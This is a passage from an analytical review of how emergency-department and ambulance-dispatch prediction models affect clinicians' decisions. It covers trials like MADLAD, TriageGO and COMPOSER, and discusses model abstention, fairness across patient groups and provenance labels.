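The physicians may have been right not to react. A 30% risk of death could mean a treatable infection or terminal cancer, and the number doesn't help a physician choose between antibiotics and a conversation about palliative care. Hospital staff admitted 62.5% of the patients in the trial, so admission, the most obvious response to a high score, was probably already planned for many of the high-scoring patients. The score also came from blood results that the physician could consider without it. The score ranked patients better than intuition did, as measured by AUC, but that comparison doesn't measure how much the score added for a physician who had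 just examined the patient.

### Admission probabilities on a dashboard in Leiden

Leiden University Medical Center, another Dutch hospital, showed staff its model's estimates much earlier in the visit. Its emergency department sees about 23,000 patients a year. In a project published in 2026, staff could open a web page with each patient's probability of admission and of discharge. The first estimate appeared shortly after the patient arrived, and the model updated it every five minutes. The page included no recommendations because clinicians who helped design it preferred to avoid extra decision rules.

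After four months, 25 physicians and nurses answered a survey. About half said they rarely used the dashboard, and 17% said they never did. Those who used it mostly did so for planning, such as seeing how many patients would probably need a bed, and less often to decide on a patient's care. The model's predictions remained good and well calibrated throughout, so poor accuracy can't explain the low use.

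Staff gave practical reasons. They had to open the page separately from the electronic record at the start of each shift. A high probability of admission did not reserve a bed or start a transfer. Nurses could see how an early warning might help with planning, but they had no authority to admit anyone. Physicians did, but they often waited for test results, a specialist's agreement or a supervisor's opinion first. If the ward was full, knowing two hours earlier that a patient would need a bed did not free one.

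Staff had asked for a display without decision rules, but then found that a display with no action attached was of little use. The intensive-care clinicians who wanted confidence intervals had likewise not yet used an AI tool, and requests made in a focus group are a poor guide to what people will use on a shift. After trying the dashboard, staff were less convinced that such a display could support their daily work, and they cared less about seeing which factors had driven a prediction.

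During the same months, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1%. The Leiden researchers did not attribute the increase to the dashboard, because few people used it, the mix of patients had changed, and an adjusted analysis found no significant association.

### A marked patient on the ambulance dispatcher's screen

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports MADLAD, a randomised trial at two Swedish dispatch centres. The trial tested a model when an ambulance became free and dispatchers had to choose which of two or more waiting patients would get it first. A nurse had already judged over the telephone that each patient needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

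The model estimated the likelihood of four outcomes: an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew, an emergency drive to hospital, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. It added these estimates, with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, to give a risk score. When the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button, the system marked the one with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The main screen did not show a number, although Spangler and colleagues describe the trial as a test of risk scores. The dispatcher could click to see further details. In the control group, the system calculated the scores but hid them. In both groups, the dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

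The team judged the choices using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which summarises how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the highest NEWS, or if the patients' scores tied.

| | Marking hidden | Marking shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 |
| Ambulance sent first to the patient the model ranked highest | 54.0% | 80.9% |
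| Correct choices | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

The marking changed which patient dispatchers chose in roughly 27 of every 100 situations. The number of correct choices rose by only about six per 100, because many of the other changes replaced one correct choice with another or one mistake with another, and some replaced a correct choice with a mistake. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, and always following the model 72.2%. Neither people nor the model is very good at identifying, over the telephone, the most ill of several apparently stable patients.

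The evidence for the six-point improvement is thin. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues report that the result's statistical significance could depend on the random seed used to fill them in. They also stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 to meet the needs of a doctoral thesis. They had not originally planned to compare dispatch times.

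Dispatchers may also have tampered with the randomisation. The team excluded 350 comparisons because no ambulance was sent before the same patients appeared in a new comparison. Of these, 200 were in the control group, more than chance would predict. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison in the hope of seeing the marking. If so, they wanted this advice, whereas physicians in Maastricht rated the added value of their score as low and staff in Leiden seldom opened their dashboard.

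The two colours tested whether people at work respond to a model's confidence, and these dispatchers hardly did. They followed 81.7% of the red markings and 80.3% of the orange ones, a difference that could easily be chance, although the model's choice was correct in 78.5% of the red situations and only 67.4% of the orange ones. This may have done little harm, because even an orange marking was right more often than the control group's choices were on average, so a dispatcher with no strong view had reason to follow either colour. The colours may also have been a poor choice, since red and orange look like degrees of urgency rather than certainty.

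### How TriageGO turns probabilities into a level

Levin and colleagues studied TriageGO in three US emergency departments. The system converts a patient's probabilities of critical care (in-hospital death or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission into an acuity level. Nurses already have to enter an acuity level for each patient. Each department has its own version of the model.

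Suppose a department assigns level 2 to anyone with at least a 10% risk of critical care, and level 4 to anyone who falls below its critical-care and surgery cut-offs and has less than a 20% probability of admission. These cut-offs are invented. A patient with a 12% risk of critical care gets level 2. A patient with a 1% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of surgery and a 15% probability of admission gets level 4.

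The written reasons beside the level come from Shapley values, which give each fact the model used a share of the gap between this patient's risk and the average risk. The program calculates a fact's share by averaging how much the estimate changes when that fact is added, across every order in which the facts could be added. Suppose the average risk of critical care is 3%. Low oxygen saturation alone would raise it to 8%, an age of 80 alone to 5%, and both together to 14%.

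| | Added first | Added second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen saturation | 5 points | 9 points | 7 points |
| Age 80 | 2 points | 6 points | 4 points |

The shares add up to 11 points, the difference between 3% and 14%. The system states these values in plain language, for example that low oxygen saturation and age raise the patient's risk. A nurse can then see that the model has used the oxygen reading but has no data on the patient's grey skin. The reasons do not show how uncertain the 14% is or how close it is to a cut-off.

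### What changed after TriageGO arrived

The three departments introduced the system one after another between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before its introduction at each site with the 180 days after, covering 174,648 visits in all.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
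| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses moved many patients out of level 3, where patients typically wait longest, and into levels 4 and 5. The number of patients in levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), although their share fell because there were more visits. An influx of minor cases can't account for the whole shift, because even if all 7,840 extra visits had been minor, they would make up less than two-thirds of the increase in levels 4 and 5.

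Whether this is better triage depends on which patients moved to lower-priority levels. Nurses in the Californian records over-triaged more than a quarter of visits, so there was probably room to send more patients to the fast track safely. But a tool that led nurses to under-triage would also put more patients in levels 4 and 5. To distinguish the two, a hospital has to compare how often nurses in each period assigned level 1 or 2 to patients who died, needed intensive care or had emergency surgery. A shorter median stay isn't enough to show that triage improved, because there are too few critically ill patients to affect the median much.

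The 19-minute fall in the median stay may also have other causes. Levin and colleagues did not randomise the patients, the nurses or the dates. They compared 180 days with the next 180 days, so the two periods covered different halves of the year, with different infections and crowding. At the first site, the earlier period began in November 2020, when the pandemic was still disrupting emergency care. After adjusting for the differences they had measured, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool. The staggered introduction makes it less likely that one event explains the change at all three sites, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain.

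Danaher, the company behind TriageGO, employs some of the authors. Analysts in a before-and-after study have to decide what to adjust for, and an independent team might decide differently, though that isn't a reason to dismiss the results. Levin and colleagues estimate that the tool raised the departments' operating margin by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every extra visit costs as much as an average one. Both estimates assume that the tool made room for the additional visits.

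### Why agreement does not show that a tool helped

A hospital that has installed a tool like TriageGO can easily count how often nurses enter the recommended level, but a high count does not necessarily mean that the tool influenced them. If nurses who usually agree with the tool triage more accurately than those who seldom do, that may suggest the tool helped them, but does not necessarily show it.

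The first problem is that people can make the same choice as the model without seeing its advice. In the Swedish control group, where the marking was hidden, dispatchers chose the model's top-ranked patient 54.0% of the time. The figure was 80.9% in the group that saw the marking, so the marking accounted for only about 27 percentage points. Without the control group, an observer would have credited the model with all of the agreement. A triage nurse and a model that read the same vital signs will often arrive at the same level independently, so hospitals should measure this baseline by running the model silently before they show its output to staff.

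Comparing nurses with each other adds a second problem, because they see different patients. Suppose two equally skilled nurses never look at the tool. With simple patients, each enters the recommended level 90% of the time and the correct level 85% of the time. With complicated patients, both figures are 60%. Nurse A works mostly at the walk-in desk, while Nurse B mostly receives ambulances.

| | Simple patients | Complicated patients | Agrees with the tool | Correct |
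|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 80 | 20 | 84% | 80% |
| Nurse B | 20 | 80 | 66% | 65% |

Nurse A agrees with the tool more often than the other nurse and is more often correct, though the tool helped neither of them. Analysts can adjust for the patient's age, complaint and vital signs, but not for the unrecorded things a nurse reacts to. Experience can also distort the comparison in either direction, since an experienced nurse may agree more often because she and the tool are both right, or less often because she catches its mistakes. Randomisation avoids these problems because it compares similar patients with and without the advice.

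### Risk alone, then risk with a recommendation

Two older studies from outside triage come closest to changing only the form of the output. Anaesthetists at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands had a model that predicts whether a surgical patient will have nausea and vomiting after the operation. They can give drugs in advance to prevent these symptoms.

In *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription*, Kappen, Moons and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 patients, to see each patient's calculated risk of nausea and vomiting or not. The display gave no advice about drugs. Anaesthetists who saw the risks matched their preventive treatment to them more closely, but their patients had no less of either symptom.

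Some of the same researchers then added a specific treatment recommendation to the risk. In their before-and-after study of 1,483 patients, *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015), nausea and vomiting did become less common when the recommendation was on the screen. The Utrecht researchers later compared the two projects in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* and described the results as very different.

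The risk-only trial shows that a risk estimate without a recommendation can influence treatment. It is less clear why this did not help patients, but the change in treatment may have been too small. Suppose that 100 patients each have a 60% risk of nausea and that one more drug lowers a patient's risk by a quarter, to 45%. If seeing the estimate leads anaesthetists to give the extra drug to ten patients, the expected number with nausea falls from 60 to 58.5. If a recommendation leads them to give it to 60 patients, the expected number falls to 51. An anaesthetist who sees only "60%" still has to work out how many drugs to give, which a recommendation would specify.

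The comparison is still imperfect. The recommendation study had no randomised control group, so nausea may have declined for other reasons, such as better anaesthetic practice or the attention that a project brings. Advice on preventing nausea is also easy to act on, because the drugs are routine, the anaesthetist can give them without asking anyone, and an unnecessary one does limited harm. In triage, a nurse who moves a patient to level 2 uses a place that another patient may need.

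### Format, timing or nothing to do

| | Output | When it appeared | Action it pointed to | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-ED | Score from 0 to 100 | After the plan | None in particular | 1 of 644 plans changed |
| Leiden | Two probabilities | From soon after arrival | None in particular | Little use |
| MADLAD | Marked patient | Before dispatch | Send the ambulance there | Model's choice followed 80.9% of the time, against 54.0% when hidden |
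| TriageGO | Level with reasons | During triage | Enter this level | Levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4% |
| Utrecht, risk only | Risk estimate | In time to give drugs | None in particular | Treatment matched risk more closely |
| Utrecht, with recommendation | Risk and advice | In time to give drugs | Give the recommended drugs | Less nausea afterwards |

The format of a model's output can't fully explain the results in the table, although it fits them fairly well. The Utrecht anaesthetists changed their treatment after seeing only a number, and advice that points to an urgent action can fail. Spangler and colleagues cite a 2021 randomised trial in which Blomberg and colleagues alerted emergency call-takers when a model detected a likely cardiac arrest. The alert made no difference, apparently because the call-takers did not act on it.

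Timing probably mattered in Maastricht, because a physician who has just explained a plan to a researcher has some reason to stand by it. Similarly, the oncologists who read a survival forecast after making their recommendations changed about 1% of them. But clinicians do revise a first answer when they can see that the new information is relevant. In the melanoma experiment, participants first diagnosed each image alone, and their accuracy rose by six percentage points after they saw the AI's diagnosis. In Leiden, staff made little use of the estimates even though they arrived early.

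The lack of an obvious action fits best with what happened in Leiden, where staff complained of it. It is also consistent with several projects that tied a model's score to a fixed response. HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026) reports that Feizi and colleagues used a model's estimate of whether each arriving patient needed a bed to decide who could be treated in a chair. The average stay fell by 11 minutes, or 4.2%, with no sign of worse care. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* describes a system that identifies patients who will need an electrocardiogram within two hours of triage. After Tsai and colleagues introduced it, staff missed fewer of these tests and found more treatable heart-rhythm problems.

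The eCART score predicts deterioration on hospital wards. In a 2022 study by Winslow and colleagues, a high score led a physician to assess the patient for intensive care, while an intermediate score led the bedside nurse to start a set of checks. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Concise Critical Appraisal* gives hospital mortality as 13.9% before the change and 8.8% after it. The study was not randomised, and a difference that large probably reflects more than the score. The bed and ward projects changed how staff worked as well as what they saw, so a new routine might have helped even with a cruder way of choosing patients.

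In a large 2024 trial, by contrast, a warning worked even though, according to the published description, it did not prescribe a treatment. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the trial included 15,965 hospital patients. For half of them, the responsible physician received a model's reading of the electrocardiogram, with a warning if the model predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The benefit was mostly among patients with high-risk readings.

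That warning, like RISKINDEX, gave physicians a prediction of death, but it had the opposite result. Trial size explains part of the contrast, since MARS-ED was too small to detect a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. But a tool that saves seven patients in 1,000 has to change the care of at least seven, and physicians in Maastricht reported fewer than two changed plans per 1,000. Two other differences seem more important. The warning singled out high-risk patients, whereas the Maastricht researchers presented a score for everyone in the intervention group. The electrocardiogram model may also have found patterns that a physician can't see in the tracing, while RISKINDEX summarised blood results that physicians interpret every day.

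So a risk score can be enough if it reaches the clinician before the decision, adds new information, and concerns a choice the clinician is free to make. Few triage nurses are in that position. They have minutes with each patient, and the main thing they control is the triage level. A recommended level suits them because they already have to choose one.

The same convenience also leads dispatchers to act on the model's errors. In the Swedish trial, about a third of the orange markings pointed to a patient who was not the most ill, but dispatchers followed four out of five orange markings.

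## Models that withhold an answer when they are unsure

Dispatchers in the Swedish trial followed the model's low-confidence markings almost as often as its high-confidence ones. If staff make so little use of displayed uncertainty, a system can instead withhold its least certain predictions. Researchers call this abstention, selective prediction or deferral. It keeps clinicians from seeing numbers that may be wrong, but they then have to decide what a missing answer means.

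### How COMPOSER decides whether to score a patient

COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, predicts sepsis, so it offers evidence from a related task rather than from assigning acuity levels. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed and tested it on 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units at two US medical centres (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). Every hour, the model processes a patient's latest vital signs and laboratory results in three steps.

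1. It gives old measurements less weight. A value measured h hours ago is multiplied by 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α²h/24))), where the program learns α separately for each kind of measurement. If α is 1, a fresh value counts in full and a day-old value counts 54%. A small neural network then condenses the record into a shorter list of numbers.
2. It runs a conformal test, which uses ranks in the same way as prediction sets do, to see whether the record resembles known cases. There are two reference sets, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without. For each set, the program calculates the share of reference records that are at least as unusual as the new one.
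3. If that share is above 5% for either set, a second network calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 1, and a score above the decision threshold raises an alarm. If neither share is above 5%, the program labels the reading "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.

Suppose the septic and non-septic reference sets each hold 1,000 records. If 30 septic records and 12 non-septic records are at least as unusual as the new patient's, the shares are 3% and 1.2%, and the reading is indeterminate. If there were 80 such septic records instead of 30, the patient would get a score.

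The test therefore responds to epistemic uncertainty, which can come from an unfamiliar patient, a typing error or a record with many gaps. It does not catch ambiguous cases, so the model still answers for a patient whose record looks ordinary and whose score falls just below the threshold.

Across more than six million hourly readings, about 20% of those from patients without sepsis were indeterminate, compared with 8% from patients with sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues deliberately created this gap by choosing reference records so that the test would seldom reject a septic patient, because they considered a missed case worse than a false alarm.

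In the emergency departments, readings from septic patients were about half as likely to be indeterminate as the others, so an indeterminate label roughly halves the odds of sepsis. By the paper's sensitivities and specificities, a reading that raises no alarm cuts the odds to between a fifth and a third of what they were. A patient with a 10% risk of sepsis before the program ran would have a risk of about 5% after an indeterminate reading and about 3% after a low one. A nurse who treated both as "low risk" would make a small mistake for most patients, but a larger one for a patient who already worried her. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggest sorting indeterminate readings by cause, so that staff could request more blood tests when a record has many gaps.

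COMPOSER raised far fewer false alarms than a plain neural network. In the second centre's emergency department, it raised 0.038 per patient per hour, compared with 0.172 for the plain network, or about one an hour among 20 patients compared with three. But its alarms were only slightly more likely to be correct, with a positive predictive value of 13.4% against 13.0%. The plain network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention. In emergency departments, predictions began two hours into the stay, when staff had more results than a triage nurse has.

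### Sepsis deaths in San Diego before and after COMPOSER

In December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER to alert nurses to possible sepsis. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert listed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that she suspected no infection, that treatment was under way, or that she would notify a physician immediately.

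Boussina and colleagues estimate that the system lowered in-hospital mortality from sepsis by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Recorded mortality fell by less than half that amount, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the system, given the season, the number of patients, Covid-19 infections and how ill the patients were. If that forecast was too high, the benefit was smaller. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

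Even if COMPOSER did save lives, this design can't show that abstention was the reason. Alerts appeared only for scores above the threshold, so an indeterminate reading and a low score looked the same to the nurse. Abstention could have helped by removing false alarms, which would have kept nurses attentive to the remaining alerts. This is plausible because each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month and left only about 6% of alerts unanswered. But the hospitals also trained the nurses, gave them regular feedback, and let them message a physician from the alert. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) add in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* that staff may have behaved differently because they knew someone was watching the results.

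To attribute any benefit to abstention, a study would have to compare COMPOSER with its indeterminate label to the same model forced to score every patient over the same months. It would also have to follow patients without sepsis, who stand to gain most from fewer false alarms. Boussina and colleagues did not measure these patients' outcomes.

### Fewer errors and more unanswered patients

A developer can make almost any model look more accurate by letting it skip the hard cases. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, measured this trade-off at triage. They used 560,486 adult visits to three US emergency departments between 2014 and 2017 to predict disposition (where the patient goes after the emergency department). They used conformal prediction to add a third output, "Don't know", for visits where the model was too uncertain, and tested the model on 56,000 visits.

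| | Answers everyone | 60% confidence required | 90% confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" | 0% | 4.9% | 34.5% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 74% | 88% |
| Specificity | 94% | 95% | 99% |

The last column looks much better than the first, but staff may make the errors that the model avoids by withholding answers. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients need admission. The model that answers for everyone misses 84 of them and wrongly predicts admission for 42 other patients, making 126 errors. Suppose also that the strict version answers for 655 patients, 150 of whom need admission. It misses 18 and wrongly predicts admission for 5, making 23 errors. The first model made its other 103 errors on the 345 patients whom the strict version leaves to staff. If staff also misjudge 103 of those patients, or about 30%, the department makes as many errors as it would with the model that answers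 for everyone.

Abstention reduces errors only if staff assess the patients the model passes back to them more accurately than it would have. They may well do so when the model is unsure because a patient is unusual, since a nurse can look at the patient and ask questions. When the case is ambiguous, the nurse may have little more information than the model had. Returned patients also take up the time of staff who may already have a queue.

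A system can instead pass its uncertain cases to another program. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does this with COMPOSER scores between 0.5 and 0.75, which are close to the alert threshold. A language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and other software ranks the possible diagnoses. The system raises an alert only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 raise an alert without this check.

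On 754 visits to the San Diego departments in May and June 2024, the positive predictive value was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both systems had a sensitivity of 70.8%. The high value is partly due to the sample, because 18.4% of these visits involved sepsis, far more than in the Epic studies. Still, the result suggests that some of the model's uncertainty came from ignoring information already in the record. Returning those cases to a nurse as unanswerable would be wasteful.

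### When hiding predictions helps and when it costs accuracy

The rule about who does better also explains the results of a simulation by Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. They used emergency records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A separate program, the auditor, estimated whether each prediction was likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system hid those it flagged.

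The researchers took clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how they would respond to the model, so no clinicians took part. The simulated clinicians accepted only predictions that a patient was in a worse condition than first thought. At triage, for example, they could move a patient from level 4 to level 2 but not from level 2 to level 4. They accepted all such predictions for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and one in five for everyone else.

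| AUC | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

The ranges in the last column cover three kinds of auditor. At discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model, showing them every prediction made them less accurate, and hiding the doubtful ones prevented most or all of that loss. The model was better at triage, so hiding predictions there removed most of the improvement it could have brought. A hospital whose triage model outperforms its nurses could therefore lose accuracy by adding an auditor.

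The exact figures depend on the simulated clinicians, although Brown and colleagues found similar patterns when they varied the one-in-five acceptance rate. It is especially doubtful that clinicians would decide exactly as if no model existed when the system hid a prediction, as the simulation assumed.

### What clinicians do when the model defers to them

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients, and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three. Clinicians read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, they saw an AI score for each disease, and half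 of these six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful.

The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either every score or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful scores. Before starting, the second group had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not mean the model had predicted the disease was absent. The results below are for the diseases with harmful predictions.

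| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the message "the model defers to you" replaced wrong predictions, clinicians went back to giving about as many unneeded treatments as they did without AI. But they still missed 42% of needed treatments, as many as when they saw a wrong prediction that the disease was unlikely.

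Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the disease was absent, despite the statement they had confirmed. Or the diseases that still had scores may have come to mind more easily and drawn attention away from the one without. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred. Neither explanation accounts for this especially well, but it shows that a deferral is not the same as having no model.

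The test favored abstention in one respect, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction and very few right ones. A real system has to estimate which predictions are wrong, and it would still show some of them. On the other hand, experience with decision-support tools might reduce the harm. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to compare these groups formally, and the clinicians who had used the tools were also older and more often physicians.

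Earlier research had been more encouraging. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people judging wildlife data became significantly more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction. In that task, the system showed or withheld a single answer. The clinicians had to interpret a missing answer alongside others that were shown, as a triage nurse would if the screen gave a patient's risk of emergency surgery but not of intensive care.

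### Ambiguous patients and unfamiliar ones

A display could avoid some of this confusion by giving the reason for the doubt. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe. They asked about software that issues prescriptions by itself but hands a case to a clinician when its confidence is low. About two-thirds of respondents considered this handover a condition for allowing such software at all. The clinicians chose what the screen should show when the evidence did not clearly favour any of several treatments, and what it should show when the model had seen too few similar patients.

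| Preferred screen | Ambiguous case | Model lacks experience |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The clinicians distinguished ambiguous cases (aleatoric uncertainty) from cases where the model lacked experience (epistemic uncertainty) without learning either term. They preferred to see competing options in ambiguous cases, which makes sense because the options show where the difficulty lies. But fewer than half wanted the model to abstain even when it lacked experience, and some wrote that they would like both displays.

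LaRocco and colleagues argue that a model outside its experience should show no recommendation, because the recommendation would be unsupported and a clinician may defer to it anyway. The respiratory experiment weakens that argument, since clinicians also changed their decisions in response to the model withholding a recommendation. The survey can't settle the question because it recorded preferences about prescribing, mostly from one university hospital system, and the Leiden dashboard showed that such preferences can be poor predictors of use.

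The clinicians' answers suggest that a triage tool should have two different screens. For a patient on the border between levels 2 and 3, it would show "level 2 or 3" with the probability of each. For a patient unlike those in the training data, it would show "No prediction: too few similar patients. This does not mean low risk." A blank space would be shorter but would leave the nurse to guess what it meant. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had confirmed a similar warning before they started, so hospitals can't count on the wording alone to prevent nurses from mistaking a missing prediction for low risk.

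### Which patients get no answer

Abstention may also leave some groups of patients with fewer or worse predictions. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed how a model's average accuracy can improve while the gap between groups widens. Suppose a model answers for 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and is less accurate for the minority. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right about the minority patients, withholding its least confident answers will not, on average, make it more accurate for them.

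| | Majority group | Minority group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model answers everyone | 810 of 900 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 890 of 1,000 (89%) |
| Correct when the model may abstain | 768 of 800 (96%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 808 of 850 (95%) |

The gap in accuracy has grown from 10 to 16 points, and half of the minority patients get no answer, compared with one in nine of the majority. A hospital that looked only at the last column would be pleased and miss both problems. A test like COMPOSER's could create the same disparities if one group's records have more missing data or its members are rare in the reference sets. The 2020 paper found that abstention could still work well if the model was equally accurate for all groups to begin with.

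Brown and colleagues looked for this problem in their simulation and mostly did not find it. For each pair of groups, divided by race, age or sex, they averaged the difference in sensitivity and the difference in false-alarm rate. If sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in the other, and the false-alarm rates are 20% and 16%, the average difference is 7 points. With their realistic models, hiding doubtful predictions was often fairer by this measure than showing them all. At triage, where the model outperformed the clinicians, hiding doubtful predictions was at least as fair as leaving the clinicians without a model. At discharge, where the clinicians outperformed the model, leaving them without it was either fairer than hiding doubtful predictions or not detectably different.

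This reassuring result comes from simulated clinicians who responded to missing predictions in the same way for every patient. If real clinicians under-treat when a model defers, the patients it defers on most often will bear most of that harm. The measure also can't show whether one group got fewer predictions than another, because it compares errors in the final decisions.

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, describe a way to adjust a trained model so that it meets set limits on both abstention and unfairness. The adjustment requires patient data but not the patients' outcomes. A hospital would still have to choose the limits. If the model is less reliable for one group, requiring equal abstention rates could force it to show predictions for that group that it should have withheld.

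## Notes that say where a prediction comes from

Abstention keeps a model's most doubtful predictions off the screen, but a prediction that does appear may still depend on a mistyped pulse, a missing oxygen reading, or training data from a hospital with very different patients. A nurse who sees only "level 3" can't tell whether any of these applies. A provenance note describes where the prediction came from.

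### Three notes for one patient

Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives short of breath. The model estimates her risk of intensive care at 4% and recommends level 3, because the department reserves level 2 for patients whose risk is 10% or higher. The screen could also show a note about the model, about this prediction, or about who is giving the advice.

| Note about | What the nurse might see | Error it could reveal |
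|---|---|---|
| The model | "Trained on adult visits to two city hospitals, 2019 to 2022. Checked here in 2025: of patients given 10%, 9% needed intensive care. Not tested in pregnancy or under 18." | Using the model for a patient unlike those it was tested on |
| This prediction | "Used: age 71, breathlessness, pulse 92 and blood pressure 134/80 (14:05). Oxygen saturation missing, 97% assumed. Main factors: age raises the risk, oxygen saturation lowers it." | A low estimate that depends on a reading nobody took |
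| The adviser | "Level 3 recommended by software, version 2.1. No clinician has reviewed it." | Mistaking the software's output for a colleague's opinion |

For this patient, the prediction note is the useful one. The model needs a value for oxygen saturation, which is missing, so the program has filled in a typical one. If the nurse measures it and finds 88%, the estimate might rise to 15% and the recommendation to level 2. The model note gives her no reason to hesitate, because the developers trained and tested the model on patients like this one.

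The prediction note could do harm if it left out the words "missing, 97% assumed". A clinician could read "Oxygen saturation lowers the risk" as a finding about this woman, when it comes from an assumed value. Written reasons such as TriageGO's are safer if they separate measured values from assumed ones. Missing blood tests can mislead in the same way. A note reading "calculated without a blood count" would remind a clinician to disregard an Epic sepsis score from the first hour.

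The adviser note may matter most after triage, when a physician sees "level 3" in the record. Suppose the choice was between levels 2 and 3, and the nurse and the model are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right for 64% of patients and both are wrong for 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the nurse accepted the model's level without judging the case separately, that level is right only 80% of the time. A physician who doesn't know whether the nurse made a separate judgment may assume that two independent opinions agreed when there was only one.

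### A one-page label for the model

The best-known model note is the "Model Facts" label, which Sendak, Gao and colleagues proposed in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020). It is a one-page summary of what a clinician should know about a model, much like the label on a medicine. Their example, for a sepsis model at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, lists the model's version, the outcome it predicts, the patients it is for, the source of its training data and its accuracy in several groups of patients. It also includes directions and warnings. One warning is not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the developers had not trained or tested it there. Another is that the model's output does not include reasons for a high score.

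Sendak and colleagues designed the label for clinicians, but they did not test whether it changed decisions. It seems more useful to a hospital choosing software. Epic's first sepsis model performed much worse at Michigan than Epic had reported. The study's co-author attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. A label stating that definition would have given a hospital good reason to test the model on its own patients before switching it on. It would have helped a nurse looking at an alert much less, because the label is the same for every patient.

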